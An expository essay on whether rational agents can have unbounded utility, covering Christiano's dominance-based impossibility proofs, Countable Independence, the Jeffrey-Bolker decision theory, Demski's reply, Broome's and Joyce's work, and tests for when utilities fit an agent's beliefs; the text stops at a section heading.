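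Another solution is to let both pleasure and suffering be unlimited but never trade one against the other. An agent might always minimise expected suffering and use expected pleasure only to break ties. No amount of pleasure then outweighs any increase in suffering, so the alternating chain can't begin. This also doesn't solve the problem with L.

Using a larger number system, such as the hyperreals, doesn't avoid these results either. The hyperreals include infinite values bigger than every real number, but the proofs don't depend on what kind of number measures utility, so changing the numbers removes none of their premises. A larger system also adds outcomes that the agent has to rank consistently.

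### Weaker rules about mixtures

After writing these proofs, Christiano became somewhat more willing to imagine giving up Dominance and even Weak Dominance. He therefore looked for a principle that would be even stranger to reject, and settled on one about indifference. If an agent is indifferent between an outcome and every lottery on an infinite list, it should be indifferent between that outcome and any mixture of the lotteries. If someone doesn't care whether they get a week in Bangkok or any of the lotteries on the list, it is hard to see why they would care when the lottery is chosen at random.

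In this version, each outcome in the alternating chain exactly cancels the one before. A 2/3 chance of X₁ and a 1/3 chance of X₋₂ is as good as X₀, and the same is true of each later pair. If the pairs in M start with X₁, every pair is as good as X₀, so M is too. If X₁ is set aside and the pairs start with X₋₂, the rest of M is as good as X₀ by the same rule. M is then an even chance of X₁ or something as good as X₀. Provided preferences are transitive and a mixture of a better and a worse lottery ranks between the two, M is better than X₀.

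With numbers attached, this is Kennaway's excluded gamble at half the stakes.

A follow-up by Christiano replaces strict preference with "at least as good" in both dominance rules. With alternating outcomes, he needs only transitivity and the rule that if every lottery on a list is at least as good as an outcome, then so is any mixture of them (and likewise for "at most as good"). He chooses the outcomes so that every pair is at most as good as X₀ when they are grouped one way, and at least as good as X₁ when they are grouped the other way. M is then at most as good as X₀ and at least as good as X₁, which contradicts X₁ being better than X₀.

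The proofs don't use utilities, but sample numbers make the differences easier to see. The baseline X₀ has utility 0 in each row, and the last two columns give the expected utility of each part of M.

| Rule about mixtures | Utilities of the outcomes in M | Pairs starting with the first outcome | First outcome alone, then pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak Dominance | 1, −3, 9, −27, 81, … | −1/3, −3, −27, … | 1, 1, 9, … |
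| Indifference | 1, −2, 4, −8, 16, … | 0, 0, 0, … | 1, 0, 0, … |
| "At least as good" | 1, −2, 7, −14, 31, … | 0, 0, 0, … | 1, 1, 1, … |

The bottom row is the starkest. M is a mixture of gambles worth exactly 0, and also a mixture of gambles worth exactly 1.

If there are no arbitrarily bad outcomes, the follow-up needs two other rules besides transitivity. One requires that if each lottery on a list is at least as good as its counterpart on another list, then so are their mixtures. The other is Intermediate Mixtures, which requires a mixture of a worse and a better lottery to be strictly between them. The proof goes back to the chain in which each outcome is more than twice as good as the last, but makes the better outcomes more likely than they were in L:

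N = ⅓X₀ + 2/9 X₁ + 4/27 X₂ + 8/81 X₄ + …

1. Replace X₁ with X₀, which is worse. N is at least as good as the result, 5/9 X₀ + 4/27 X₂ + 8/81 X₄ + …
2. Regroup the result as 1/9 X₀ + 8/27(½X₀ + ½X₂) + 16/81(½X₀ + ½X₄) + …
3. Each gamble in brackets is better than the outcome one place earlier in the chain, so replace it with that outcome. N is therefore at least as good as N* = 1/9 X₀ + 8/27 X₁ + 16/81 X₂ + …
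4. N* is better than X₀, and N is the same lottery as ¼X₀ + ¾N*. By Intermediate Mixtures, N* is strictly better than N, which contradicts step 3.

An agent can avoid this contradiction by being indifferent among all infinitely good lotteries, which violates Intermediate Mixtures. Christiano rejects this indifference because the agent would ignore large differences in probability. If any chance of the St. Petersburg gamble makes a lottery infinitely good, the agent is indifferent between a 1% chance of the gamble with a 99% chance of a billion years of torture, and a 99% chance of the gamble with a 1% chance of the torture.

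A more moderate defence is that decision theorists developed their rules for finite cases and may have to limit them in infinite ones. The St. Petersburg gamble is better than any of its possible results, so perhaps no rule that works by comparing results should apply to it. Christiano answers that some rules are part of what "utility" means. If an agent can prefer every lottery in a mixture to some outcome, yet not consider the mixture at least as good as that outcome, he no longer considers the agent an expected utility maximiser. He may be right about the term, but that doesn't prove that the agent is irrational.

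### Countable Independence

Christiano's dominance rules are closely related to an older axiom, Countable Independence. It requires that if each of countably many lotteries in a mixture is replaced by one that is at least as good, the new mixture is at least as good as the old one. If any replacement with positive probability is strictly better, the new mixture must be strictly better. Russell (2020), in *Non-Archimedean Preferences Over Countable Lotteries*, points out that the same rule for finite mixtures is equivalent to von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom, as long as preferences are complete and transitive.

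The argument for extending it to infinite mixtures comes from a story of Savage's. A businessman would buy a property if he knew that the Republican was going to win the next election, and also if he knew that the Democrat was, so he should buy it without waiting for the result. Russell sees no reason why the number of possible answers should matter. (The version of this rule for events rather than lotteries is the Countable Sure Thing Principle.)

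Russell and Isaacs show that Countable Independence is incompatible with lotteries like the St. Petersburg gamble, which is better than every outcome it can give. Suppose S is such a lottery. S is a mixture of its outcomes, so by Countable Independence, replacing each outcome with S gives a mixture strictly better than S. But a mixture of copies of S is S, so S would have to be strictly better than itself, which is impossible.

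Russell credits David Blackwell and M. A. Girshick (1954) and Peter Hammond (1998) with the result that a complete and transitive ranking of all countable lotteries satisfies both Countable Independence and continuity if and only if some bounded, real-valued utility function represents the ranking.

If utility is bounded, every lottery has a finite expected utility, and the expected utility of a mixture is the average of its parts' expected utilities, even if there are infinitely many parts. Making some parts better and none worse therefore raises the mixture's expected utility.

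In the other direction, ordinary independence and continuity are enough to give every lottery a real number, so that the number for any finite mixture is the average of the numbers for its parts. If these numbers had no upper limit, we could build a St. Petersburg gamble Z with lotteries as its prizes. By Countable Independence, Z would be at least as good as each of its truncated versions, so no real number would be high enough for Z. The numbers therefore have an upper limit and, by the same reasoning, a lower limit.

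Once utilities are bounded, expected utility also follows for lotteries with infinitely many outcomes. We can split such a lottery into its first n outcomes and the rest. The rest can change the lottery's value by at most their total probability times a fixed amount, and that probability shrinks towards zero as n grows.

The impossibility comes from combining a ranking of all lotteries with a rule about infinite mixtures. Russell notes that some rankings of all countable lotteries satisfy ordinary independence and have unbounded real utilities. An agent with such a ranking can rank L, M and N, but must violate Countable Independence somewhere.

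Without continuity, Countable Independence allows some outcomes to be infinitely better than others, but it still forbids Christiano's chain. Lists of real numbers can represent such infinite differences. Russell and Isaacs's Limitedness condition rules out any endless sequence of lotteries in which each is at least twice as good as the last. They prove that a complete and transitive ranking satisfies Countable Independence exactly when it satisfies ordinary independence and Limitedness.

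### Must preferences cover every probability distribution?

All these proofs assume that the agent's preferences cover every probability distribution over outcomes, just as Savage assumes that the agent ranks every act. Christiano's proofs need L, M or N to be in the ranking, and Countable Independence presupposes that any countable mixture of ranked lotteries is also ranked. The proofs work by regrouping such lotteries, so they don't go through if the ranking omits them.

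The missing lotteries would all be divergent. In L, for example, each outcome is half as probable as the one before but more than twice as good relative to X₀. The products of probability and utility therefore never shrink towards zero, and their sum is infinite.

Christiano grants that it is plausible to reject this premise, and even thinks that anyone committed to unbounded utility should do so. But he would go further than removing a few lotteries. He would stop using probabilities to represent uncertainty, and the agent would have no preferences among lotteries at all. It would instead have preferences about uncertain states of affairs, and describing them would require new mathematics. He argues that nobody ever chooses between lotteries as such, because a lottery is only a way of describing what the agent doesn't know.

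The obvious milder alternative is to allow only simple lotteries. Christiano thinks this gives up the spirit of unbounded utility. If only finitely many outcomes are possible, one of them is the best and utility is bounded. If there are infinitely many outcomes but each decision involves only finitely many, he asks in what sense the others exist for the agent. When his parents decided how to raise him, for example, their choice affected how he would behave in every decision he might face. If there are infinitely many such decisions, his parents were choosing among lotteries with infinitely many outcomes, even if each of his own decisions has only finitely many.

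One could also represent an agent's beliefs as a sequence of simple lotteries, each including more possibilities than the last. Two agents could then assign every outcome the same final probability but have different preferences because their sequences differ. Christiano doubts that this is much use unless someone can explain what in the agent's state of knowledge determines the sequence, and which preferences among sequences would be sensible.

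The example of the parents is a good argument against allowing only simple lotteries, but it doesn't show that every lottery has to be allowed. If the child is unlikely enough to face the decisions with the highest stakes, the parents' lottery has a finite expected utility even though it has infinitely many outcomes. Fishburn's restricted set and Wakker's list of acts can then include it, so it is possible to allow more than the simple lotteries without allowing all lotteries. The set can contain every finite mixture of its members, because a finite mixture of lotteries with finite expected utility also has finite expected utility, but it can't contain every countable mixture.

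Christiano raises another objection to this middle position. He thinks an agent that considers unbounded utility possible should give some probability to one day facing a St. Petersburg gamble, and any such probability makes every option's expected utility infinite. He suspects that his own beliefs already imply infinite expected values for quantities such as the number of happy people in the universe. If so, the lotteries the middle position leaves out include the choices people make every day, and its defenders must explain why a reasonable agent's probabilities would fall faster than the stakes rise.

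The main positions on unbounded utility can each escape these proofs, but they give up different premises:

| Position | Premise it gives up |
|---|---|
| Utility is bounded | The endless chain of outcomes, each more than twice as good as the last |
| Utility may be unbounded if the agent's beliefs fit it | Preferences over every probability distribution |
| Divergent lotteries stay in the ranking under weaker rules | Dominance for infinite mixtures, and with it Countable Independence |

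## The Jeffrey-Bolker theory: ranking only what the agent thinks possible

The proofs that bound utility all rely on made-up acts or lotteries. In Richard Jeffrey's decision theory (1965), an agent ranks only propositions it thinks could be true, and it doesn't have to rank those acts or lotteries. Ethan Bolker supplied the mathematics in *Functions resembling quotients of measures* (1966) and related the theory to older ones in *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability* (1967). His axioms allow unbounded utility. They also leave open some things that Savage's axioms settle, including, in some cases, whether an agent's utility is bounded.

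### Propositions instead of acts and outcomes

A proposition is something that can be true or false, such as "it rains tomorrow" or "I go for a swim with friends". We can think of it as the set of possible worlds in which it is true. "A or B" is the union of A and B, and "not A" is the set of all worlds outside A. In Savage's theory, the agent has probabilities for events, utilities for outcomes and preferences among acts, whereas in Jeffrey's it has all three for propositions. For example, "I take the bus" describes an act, but the agent can also consider how probable it is and how good it would be to learn that it is true.

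Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, illustrates the difference with one of Savage's outcomes, a refreshing swim with friends. Savage gives the swim a utility of its own. But a swimmer may get cramp, and a swimmer with cramp may drown, so the value of the swim depends on how probable these things are. Suppose the agent sees an 18% chance that it will swim without getting cramp, which is worth 10, and a 2% chance that it will swim and get cramp, which is worth −40. Given that it swims, the chances are 90% and 10%, so the swim is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−40) = 5. In general, for propositions A and B that can't both be true,

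U(A or B) = [P(A)U(A) + P(B)U(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)]

"I swim and get cramp" divides in the same way, into cases where the agent drowns and cases where it doesn't. Bolker assumes that propositions can be divided like this forever, so no proposition is a final outcome whose value doesn't depend on the agent's beliefs.

The propositions form a Boolean algebra, which means that if A and B are in it, so are "not A", "A or B" and "A and B". The algebra therefore contains "A and not A", which can't be true. The agent ranks every proposition in the algebra except this impossible one. If the agent gives some other proposition a probability of zero, Bolker leaves that proposition out of the algebra.

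This removes the strange acts in Savage's ranking, such as arriving on a cancelled flight. The forum post *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* calls this feature "austerity" and argues that a theory of an agent who is part of the world should have it. Another advantage, according to the post, is that Jeffrey's algebra can include propositions about the agent's own choices and beliefs.

### The axioms and Bolker's existence theorem

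Bolker assumes that the algebra is atomless and complete. In an atomless algebra, every proposition except the impossible one divides into two incompatible propositions, neither of them impossible. A coin toss that the agent doesn't care about is enough to divide a proposition in this way. Completeness means that for any set of mutually incompatible propositions in the algebra, even an infinite set, the algebra also contains the proposition that one of them is true.

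The agent's preferences have to satisfy four axioms:

- Ordering: the ranking is complete and transitive.
- Continuity: suppose each proposition in an infinite list includes the one before, and together they make up A. If A is better than B, then from some point on, everything in the list is better than B. The same goes for "worse", and for lists that shrink towards A instead of growing.
- Averaging: for incompatible A and B, if A is better than B, then "A or B" is worse than A and better than B. If the agent is indifferent between A and B, it is also indifferent between each of them and "A or B".
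- Impartiality: suppose A, B and C are incompatible with one another, and the agent is indifferent between A and B but not between A and C. If it is indifferent between "A or C" and "B or C", then it is also indifferent between "A or D" and "B or D", for every D incompatible with A and B.

Few agents have a complete ranking of everything they can think of. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most decision theorists follow Jeffrey in requiring only that an agent could fill the gaps in its preferences without breaking the other rules.

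The theory replaces independence with averaging. If an agent would rather go to Cardiff than to Bangkok, it should rank the news that it is going to one or the other between the news that it is going to Cardiff and the news that it is going to Bangkok. Independence also ranks a mixture of two lotteries between them, but it does so for every probability and has many other consequences. Averaging doesn't directly conflict with the common choices in Allais's example.

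The Impartiality axiom concerns a test for whether an agent considers two propositions equally probable. Suppose an agent is indifferent between rain in the morning only and rain in the afternoon only, and prefers a dry day to either. If it is also indifferent between "morning rain or a dry day" and "afternoon rain or a dry day", it must consider the two kinds of rain equally probable. Otherwise, it would prefer the disjunction with the less probable rain, which would give better odds of a dry day. Impartiality requires this test to give the same result whatever we use in place of the dry day.

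This explanation assumes that the agent weighs value by probability, which is what the axioms are supposed to establish. Jeffrey admitted as much: "The axiom is there because we need it." Broome points out that Savage's P4, which serves the same purpose using bets, has the same weakness.

Bolker's existence theorem is that if preferences on a complete atomless algebra satisfy these axioms, there are a probability measure P and a signed measure v such that A is at least as good as B exactly when

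v(A)/P(A) ≥ v(B)/P(B)

A signed measure adds up over incompatible propositions, as probability does, but it can be negative. The agent's utility function is U(A) = v(A)/P(A), so v is probability times utility. In the swimming example, v is 0.18 × 10 = 1.8 for the swim without cramp and 0.02 × (−40) = −0.8 for the swim with cramp, so v for the swim as a whole is 1.8 − 0.8 = 1. The swim has probability 0.2, so its utility is 1/0.2 = 5, as before.

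The ranking excludes propositions with zero probability because of averaging. Suppose A is better than B, and B has probability zero. Then "A or B" has the same utility as A, but averaging requires it to be worse than A.

A commenter on *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* objects that events with zero probability can still happen. A fair coin, for example, could land tails forever. The usual way to build an atomless algebra is to treat two propositions as the same if they differ only by an event of zero probability. "Tails forever" then counts as impossible, and the agent can't have a preference about it. This restricts agents that care about such things, but utility can still be unbounded.

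### Why a St. Petersburg gamble isn't always available

Other theories combine prospects into gambles by attaching them to states or probabilities. An agent might have to rank a gamble that gives fine weather tomorrow if a coin lands heads and rain if it lands tails. A coin can't control the weather, so the agent has to imagine a world with different causal laws. In Jeffrey's theory, the agent ranks the proposition "fine weather or rain" and weights each outcome by how probable it already thinks that outcome is. If it thinks fine weather is four times as probable as rain, fine weather gets four times the weight. Jeffrey considered this the main advantage of his theory.

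Broome uses the same difference to explain why other theories have to bound utility. If utility is unbounded, anyone who can choose the probabilities can construct a St. Petersburg gamble, but in Jeffrey's theory no one can choose them.

This explanation needs refining, because Jeffrey's agent does rank gambles at odds other than its forecast. Suppose fine weather has a probability of 80% and rain 20%, and the agent will flip a fair coin twice. "Fine weather and two heads" has a probability of 20%, and if the agent doesn't care about the coin, it is as good as fine weather. So "fine weather and two heads, or rain" is an even gamble between fine weather and rain, although the coin doesn't affect the weather. A theorem of Liapounoff's, which Broome uses in his proofs, implies that in an atomless algebra, for any probability smaller than a proposition's own, the proposition has a part with that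 probability and the same utility as the whole.

But trimming can only reduce probabilities. Suppose the agent thinks it may win a prize worth 2ⁿ, for n = 1, 2, 3, …, and gives each prize a probability of 4⁻ⁿ, with no prize otherwise. Its utility is unbounded, but its expected utility is ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 1. To build a St. Petersburg gamble from these prizes, we need to trim them so that each is half as probable as the one before. Suppose the whole gamble has a total probability of 1 in 1,000. The first nine prizes are probable enough, but the tenth needs a probability of 1 in 1,024,000 and the agent gives it only 1 in 1,048,576. If the total is smaller, the same problem arises at a later prize. The agent's ranking therefore contains truncated St. Petersburg gambles of every length, but not the full gamble.

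An agent whose beliefs allow the full gamble can't satisfy Bolker's axioms, because averaging excludes infinite values of v. The axioms therefore limit which beliefs can be combined with which utilities.

A stranger can still offer the gamble, and the agent can rank the proposition "I accept the stranger's offer." Its utility depends on what the agent thinks will happen after accepting, not on the probabilities the stranger quotes. If the agent doubts that the stranger can pay, and doubts it more for larger prizes, accepting can have a small finite utility.

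### Demski's reply to Christiano

Abram Demski, who also works on AI alignment, used Jeffrey's theory to answer Christiano's proofs. The proofs require the agent to rank particular lotteries, but Jeffrey's agent ranks only the propositions in its algebra. Applying the proofs to this agent would require extra axioms to ensure that its algebra contains the necessary propositions. Demski therefore thought that Christiano hadn't shown unbounded utilities to be impossible, and that they are "only consistent with specific beliefs".

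At first, Demski suggested that the agent could drop continuity, which he considers poorly motivated. He then corrected himself, distinguishing two ways to keep unbounded utility. If all expected utilities are real numbers, the agent can satisfy every axiom, including continuity, but it can't consider divergent lotteries possible. If expected utilities can be hyperreal, it can consider them possible, but it has to give up continuity. Demski conceded that such an agent might violate Dominance.

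The first half of the correction is right about Bolker's axioms. The agent with prizes worth 2ⁿ is an example, because its probabilities and its v both add up to finite totals over all the prizes. Any ranking by v/P, with P always positive and v always finite, satisfies averaging because the utility of a disjunction is a weighted average. It satisfies impartiality because two equally good propositions that pass the test for equal probability have the same P and the same v. If P and v are also countably additive, the ranking is continuous. So unbounded utility is consistent with the axioms, without any further argument about which lotteries are reasonable.

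In Bolker's version of the theory, continuity and a complete algebra imply countable additivity, although no axiom mentions it. Another of Demski's remarks therefore doesn't fit this version. He says that the axioms assume nothing like countable additivity, so the value of an infinite lottery is partly subjective even after the agent has settled the values of all its finite parts.

To see why, suppose that infinitely many incompatible propositions B₁, B₂, B₃ and so on together make up B, but that their probabilities add up to less than P(B). Let D be better than B and incompatible with it. By continuity, the utility of the first n parts together approaches that of B as n grows. But their total probability stays below P(B) by at least a fixed amount, so D has more weight in "D, or one of the first n parts" than in "D or B". The first disjunction therefore remains better than the second by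 more than some fixed amount. This contradicts continuity, which requires the utility of the first to approach that of the second as n grows.

The same kind of reasoning applies to v, so the utility of an infinite disjunction is the sum of its parts' v divided by the sum of their probabilities. The agent can't set this utility independently, so unlike Cassese's agent with a bubble, it can't value an infinite lottery at more than its expected utility. Demski's remark could still be true of the theory he prefers, which has no continuity axiom.

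### One ranking, many utility functions

Savage's axioms determine the agent's probabilities completely, and its utilities except for the choice of zero and unit. Bolker's axioms determine less. Suppose P and v represent an agent's preferences. According to his uniqueness theorem, P′ and v′ represent the same preferences if and only if there are constants a, b, c and d such that

P′ = cv + dP

v′ = av + bP

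and these conditions hold:

- ad − bc > 0
- cv(T) + d = 1, where T is the proposition that is true in every possible world
- cv(A) + dP(A) > 0 for every proposition A in the ranking

Since v = PU, the new probabilities and utilities are

P′(A) = P(A)(cU(A) + d)

U′(A) = (aU(A) + b)/(cU(A) + d)

U′ is a fractional linear transformation of U. The first condition makes U′ increase whenever U does, so the order of the propositions stays the same. The second makes the new probabilities add up to 1, and the third keeps them positive. If c = 0, then d = 1, so the probabilities stay the same and only the zero and unit of the utility scale can change, as in the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem. If c isn't 0, the probabilities and utilities both change, but the agent's preferences don't.

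For example, let n be the proposition that a fair coin first lands heads on flip n. The agent gives n the probability P(n) = 2⁻ⁿ and the utility U(n) = n − 2, so the agent's utility has no upper limit. (The agent can divide each n further, for example by how later flips land, so the algebra is atomless.) The expected utility of the whole sequence is 0, because the first heads comes on flip 2 on average. Now let a = 1, b = 0, c = ½ and d = 1. The new functions are P′(n) = n/2ⁿ⁺¹ and U′(n) = 2 − 4/n.

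| First heads on flip | P | U | P′ | U′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | −1 | 1/4 | −2 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 1 | 3/16 | 2/3 |
| 4 | 1/16 | 2 | 1/8 | 1 |
| 5 | 1/32 | 3 | 5/64 | 6/5 |
| 10 | 1/1,024 | 8 | 5/1,024 | 8/5 |

U rises without limit, but U′ never reaches 2. Yet they represent the same preferences, including those about disjunctions such as "1 or 3" and "1 or 4". Flip 4 is better than flip 3 but less probable, so it isn't obvious which disjunction is better. Their utilities are −3/5 and −2/3 with P and U, and −6/7 and −1 with P′ and U′, so "1 or 3" is better either way.

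The two descriptions agree because v is the same in both. The second makes late flips more probable but less valuable, and the changes cancel out. The constant c can be any number from 0 up to but not including 1. Utility is unbounded if c = 0, and otherwise never exceeds 1/c.

As Broome explains, a utility function that is unbounded in only one direction can always be turned into a bounded one like this. A bounded utility function that approaches its upper limit without reaching it can also be turned into an unbounded one. For example, setting c = −½ turns U′ in the table back into U. Broome concludes that unbounded utility needn't mean that anything is extremely desirable.

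This is very different from the von Neumann-Morgenstern theory, in which an agent with unbounded utility would take a tiny chance of a great enough prize. We can use that to test for unbounded utility only if we know the probabilities. Suppose we trim flip 2 and flip 5 to parts equally probable under P. The disjunction of the two parts is then an even chance of flip 2 or flip 5, and the agent prefers it to flip 3. Under P′, the same disjunction gives flip 5 a probability of 5/7. An observer who knows only the agent's preferences can't tell whether it is willing to take long odds for a large prize or thinks the odds are shorter and the prize smaller.

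If an agent's utility is unbounded in both directions, only one probability function fits its preferences. Broome gives an example in which a number x is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and its utility is log x − log(1 − x). This falls without limit as x approaches 0 and rises without limit as x approaches 1, but the expected utility is 0. If c = 1/10 and d = 1, then cU + d is negative wherever utility is below −10, so "x is less than 0.00004" would have a negative probability. With c = −1/10, the same thing happens to "x is greater than 0.99996". Moving c closer to 0 only moves the negative probabilities to values of x closer to 0 or 1, so c has to be 0. That makes P unique, and U unique apart from its zero and unit, so Demski's phrase about specific beliefs is literally true for these agents.

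It is less clear what distinguishes such preferences. They have no best or worst proposition, but the same is true of preferences represented by utilities between −1 and 1 that come arbitrarily close to both without reaching either. Jeffrey gave an exact condition, but Broome finds it intuitively opaque.

Broome needs this kind of unbounded utility to prove his version of a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi in Jeffrey's theory. Roughly, the theorem is that if individuals and society all have preferences that fit expected utility theory, and society prefers whatever everybody prefers, then social utility is the sum of individual utilities. Broome assumes, among other things, that everyone's utility is unbounded above and below, because otherwise the theorem can fail. He admits that it would be a large coincidence if everyone's preferences were like that.

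### Adding a ranking of confidence

If the same preferences fit both P and P′, preferences don't always determine which of two propositions an agent considers more probable. Under P, the first heads is more likely to come on flip 1 (probability 1/2) than on flip 2 or 3 (3/8), but under P′ it is less likely to (1/4 versus 7/16). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that this may be one of the main reasons economists have largely ignored Jeffrey's theory, since many think preferences are the only attitudes that behaviour directly reveals.

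The philosopher James Joyce thinks the theory is right about this, because reasonable rules about preferences shouldn't be enough to determine someone's beliefs. He adds a second ranking, of how confident the agent is in each proposition. Further axioms govern this ranking and keep it consistent with the agent's preferences. Joyce (1999) explains in *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory* that the two rankings together determine a unique, countably additive P, and determine utility except for its zero and unit. Richard Bradley gets the same uniqueness by adding conditional propositions ("if A, then B") to the algebra.

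In the coin example, a few judgements of confidence are enough to determine c. If the agent considers flip 1 more probable than "flip 2 or 3", c must be less than 1/5. If it also considers flip 1 exactly as probable as all the later flips together, c must be 0, so the agent's utility is unbounded. With Joyce's addition, there is therefore a fact about whether this agent's utility is bounded, but that fact depends on the agent's beliefs as well as its preferences.

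### Evidence and causation

A more common complaint about Jeffrey's theory is that it treats evidence as if it were causation. Broome uses an example of David Lewis's, in which you and your twin each choose whether to act nicely or nastily. You care only about your own payoff:

| | Your twin acts nicely | Your twin acts nastily |
|---|---|---|
| You act nicely | 5 | 0 |
| You act nastily | 7 | 1 |

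You and your twin think alike, so suppose there is a 90% chance that you will both make the same choice. In Jeffrey's theory, "I act nicely" is worth 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 0 = 4.5, and "I act nastily" is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 7 = 1.6. But your choice has no effect on your twin's, and acting nastily is better for you whatever your twin does. Most people conclude that a selfish person should act nastily. Savage's theory gives the same answer if your twin's choice is treated as the state, because the probability of the state then doesn't depend on what you choose.

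Broome replies that Jeffrey's theory gives the right answer here as a theory of value, and that the example counts against it only as a theory of decision. If you learned that you were going to act nicely, you would have good reason to be pleased, because your twin would probably do the same. It would be better for you if you acted nicely, even if you ought to act nastily. This is a reasonable defence if the aim is to know how good things are. But Broome accepts that the purpose of valuing things is ultimately to help us decide, so we still need a theory of decision.

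Joyce offers a theory that keeps most of Bolker's framework. His agent ranks propositions while supposing that it performs a given act. The result is Jeffrey's theory if the agent treats the act as evidence, and causal decision theory if it considers only what the act would cause. The agent's preferences under each supposition have to satisfy Bolker's axioms. Someone who rejects Jeffrey's advice about the twins can therefore still allow unbounded utility, as long as expected utility is finite whichever act the agent supposes.

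Suppositions also help when an agent is certain what it will do. An agent that is certain it will take the bus gives every alternative a probability of zero, so Jeffrey's theory can't rank those alternatives. Joyce allows the agent to suppose things it is certain are false, so it can judge that walking would have been better than driving. But this also brings back hypothetical choices of the kind that caused trouble for Savage. If the agent must consider what the St. Petersburg gamble would be worth if a bank could pay every prize, it can't assign the gamble a real-number value. Joyce's theorem requires the agent to suppose each act open to it, but doesn't require it to suppose that such a bank exists.

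## Which unbounded utilities fit which beliefs

Bolker's axioms allow unbounded utility only if it fits the agent's beliefs. Some people who replied to Christiano's proofs think the same condition applies to unbounded utility in general. They think the trouble comes from utilities that grow too fast for the agent's probabilities, so an agent can value outcomes without limit as long as it considers the extreme ones unlikely enough. If the agent has real-valued utilities and countably additive probabilities, there is an exact test of whether the extreme outcomes are unlikely enough.

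Suppose exactly one of the propositions E₁, E₂, E₃ and so on is true, and the agent cares only about which one. If Eₙ has probability pₙ and utility uₙ, the agent's utilities fit its beliefs when

p₁|u₁| + p₂|u₂| + p₃|u₃| + …

is finite. The bars indicate absolute values, so a utility of −5 counts as 5. The mathematical term for a utility function that passes this test is "integrable".

### Why the sum has to be finite

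In the Jeffrey-Bolker theory, v is probability times utility, and Broome notes that averaging rules out infinite values of v. To see why, let G be the proposition that the agent plays the St. Petersburg gamble. Suppose G has a probability of 1 in 1,000 and we give it an infinite v. Let B be an incompatible proposition with a probability of ½ and a utility of 5, so that v(B) is 2.5. Then

U(G or B) = (∞ + 2.5) / (0.001 + 0.5) = ∞

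G is also worth infinity, so the agent is indifferent between G and "G or B". But B is worse than G, so averaging requires "G or B" to be worse than G too. The agent remains indifferent however probable or horrible we make B, because G's infinite value outweighs anything we join to it.

Giving G an ordinary finite value instead, such as 50, would violate continuity. The proposition that the agent plays and the first heads comes within n flips has a v of n/1,000 and a probability of (1 − 2⁻ⁿ)/1,000, so its utility is n/(1 − 2⁻ⁿ), which is always more than n. If G is worth 50, something worth 60 is better than G, so by continuity it must also be better than "heads within n flips" once n is large enough. But from n = 60 onwards, "heads within n flips" is worth more than 60. The same argument works against any other finite value, so G can't be in the ranking.

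All the prizes in G are positive. If there are losses too, pₙuₙ can have a finite sum even though pₙ|uₙ| doesn't. Suppose that when the first heads comes on flip n, the agent gains 2ⁿ/n if n is odd and loses 2ⁿ/n if n is even. Multiplying by the probabilities gives

1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + 1/5 − 1/6 + …

which adds up to about 0.69. But if we take two losses after every gain, we get

1 − 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/3 − 1/6 − 1/8 + …

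which has exactly the same terms but adds up to about 0.35. A disjunction is the same proposition in whatever order we list its parts, so it can't have both values.

A more direct objection is also available. The agent's algebra is complete, so it contains the proposition that n is odd, meaning here that the agent's utility is positive. The v of this proposition is 1 + 1/3 + 1/5 + …, which is infinite, so it swamps other propositions just as G does. The gains and the losses must therefore each have a finite total. The test uses the sum of absolute values because it adds the sizes of these two totals. Wakker considers the problem harder when both totals are infinite, because the expected utility is then undefined rather than infinite.

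The test also needs countable additivity. Suppose, as in Savage's example, that the states are the whole numbers and each has probability 0. If state n has utility n, every term in the sum is 0, so the utility function seems to pass, even though for any number, however large, the agent is certain to get more utility than that. The sum doesn't reflect this because the probabilities of the individual states add up to 0, not 1. Cassese, who assumes only finite additivity, therefore needs a more general integral, under which this utility function fails.

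### Testing utilities against a coin

Suppose the agent cares only about when a coin first lands heads. If the coin is fair, the probability that the first heads comes on flip n is 2⁻ⁿ. If the coin lands heads two thirds of the time, the probability is 2 × 3⁻ⁿ. The table gives the expected utility in each case.

| Utility if the first heads is on flip n | Fair coin | Coin that lands heads two thirds of the time |
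|---|---|---|
| 1.5ⁿ | 3 | 2 |
| 2ⁿ/n² | 1.64 | 1.67 |
| 2ⁿ/n | Infinite | 2.20 |
| 2ⁿ | Infinite | 4 |
| 3ⁿ | Infinite | Infinite |

With the fair coin and a utility of 1.5ⁿ, for example, each product is 0.75ⁿ, and 0.75 + 0.75² + 0.75³ + … = 3. A utility of 2ⁿ/n² eventually grows faster than 1.5ⁿ, but the sum of its products, 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, is also finite.

The difference between 2ⁿ/n² and 2ⁿ/n is easy to miss. With the fair coin, the second has expected utility 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit but very slowly. The first thousand flips contribute about 7.5 and the first million about 14.4, so someone who added up the first million terms could easily think the sum was levelling off.

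It is more reliable to check how much expected utility comes from above a high cap on the prizes. If the expected utility is finite, we can make that contribution as small as we like by raising the cap. Wakker bases his truncation-continuity condition on this property. With the fair coin and a utility of 1.5ⁿ, the flips after the twentieth contribute less than 0.01 in total. With a utility of 2ⁿ, they contribute an infinite amount, as do the flips after the trillionth.

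The row for 2ⁿ describes two agents that want exactly the same things. The agent that is certain the coin is biased values the gamble at 4 and can compare it with anything else, but the agent that thinks the coin is fair can't give it a value.

The normal distribution fits many unbounded utility functions, because its extreme values are very improbable, but it doesn't fit all of them. If x is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, a utility of eˣ has an expected value of about 1.65, but a utility of e to the power of x² has an infinite expected value.

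Wakker credits Ryan (1974) with a shortcut for lotteries over money. Suppose an agent can't end up with less than nothing, and each extra dollar adds no more utility than the one before. Then any lottery with a finite expected payout also has a finite expected utility, whatever the agent's exact utility function. This is because the graph of the agent's utility never rises above some straight line, so the expected utility can't exceed the line's value at the expected payout.

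In general, we do need to know it. In 1970, the statistician Morris DeGroot first found the agent's utilities from simple lotteries, then added the lotteries whose expected utility is finite. Wakker objects that this method selects lotteries by their utilities, which nobody can observe, rather than by the agent's preferences. He states his own conditions only in terms of preferences.

### No beliefs fit every utility function

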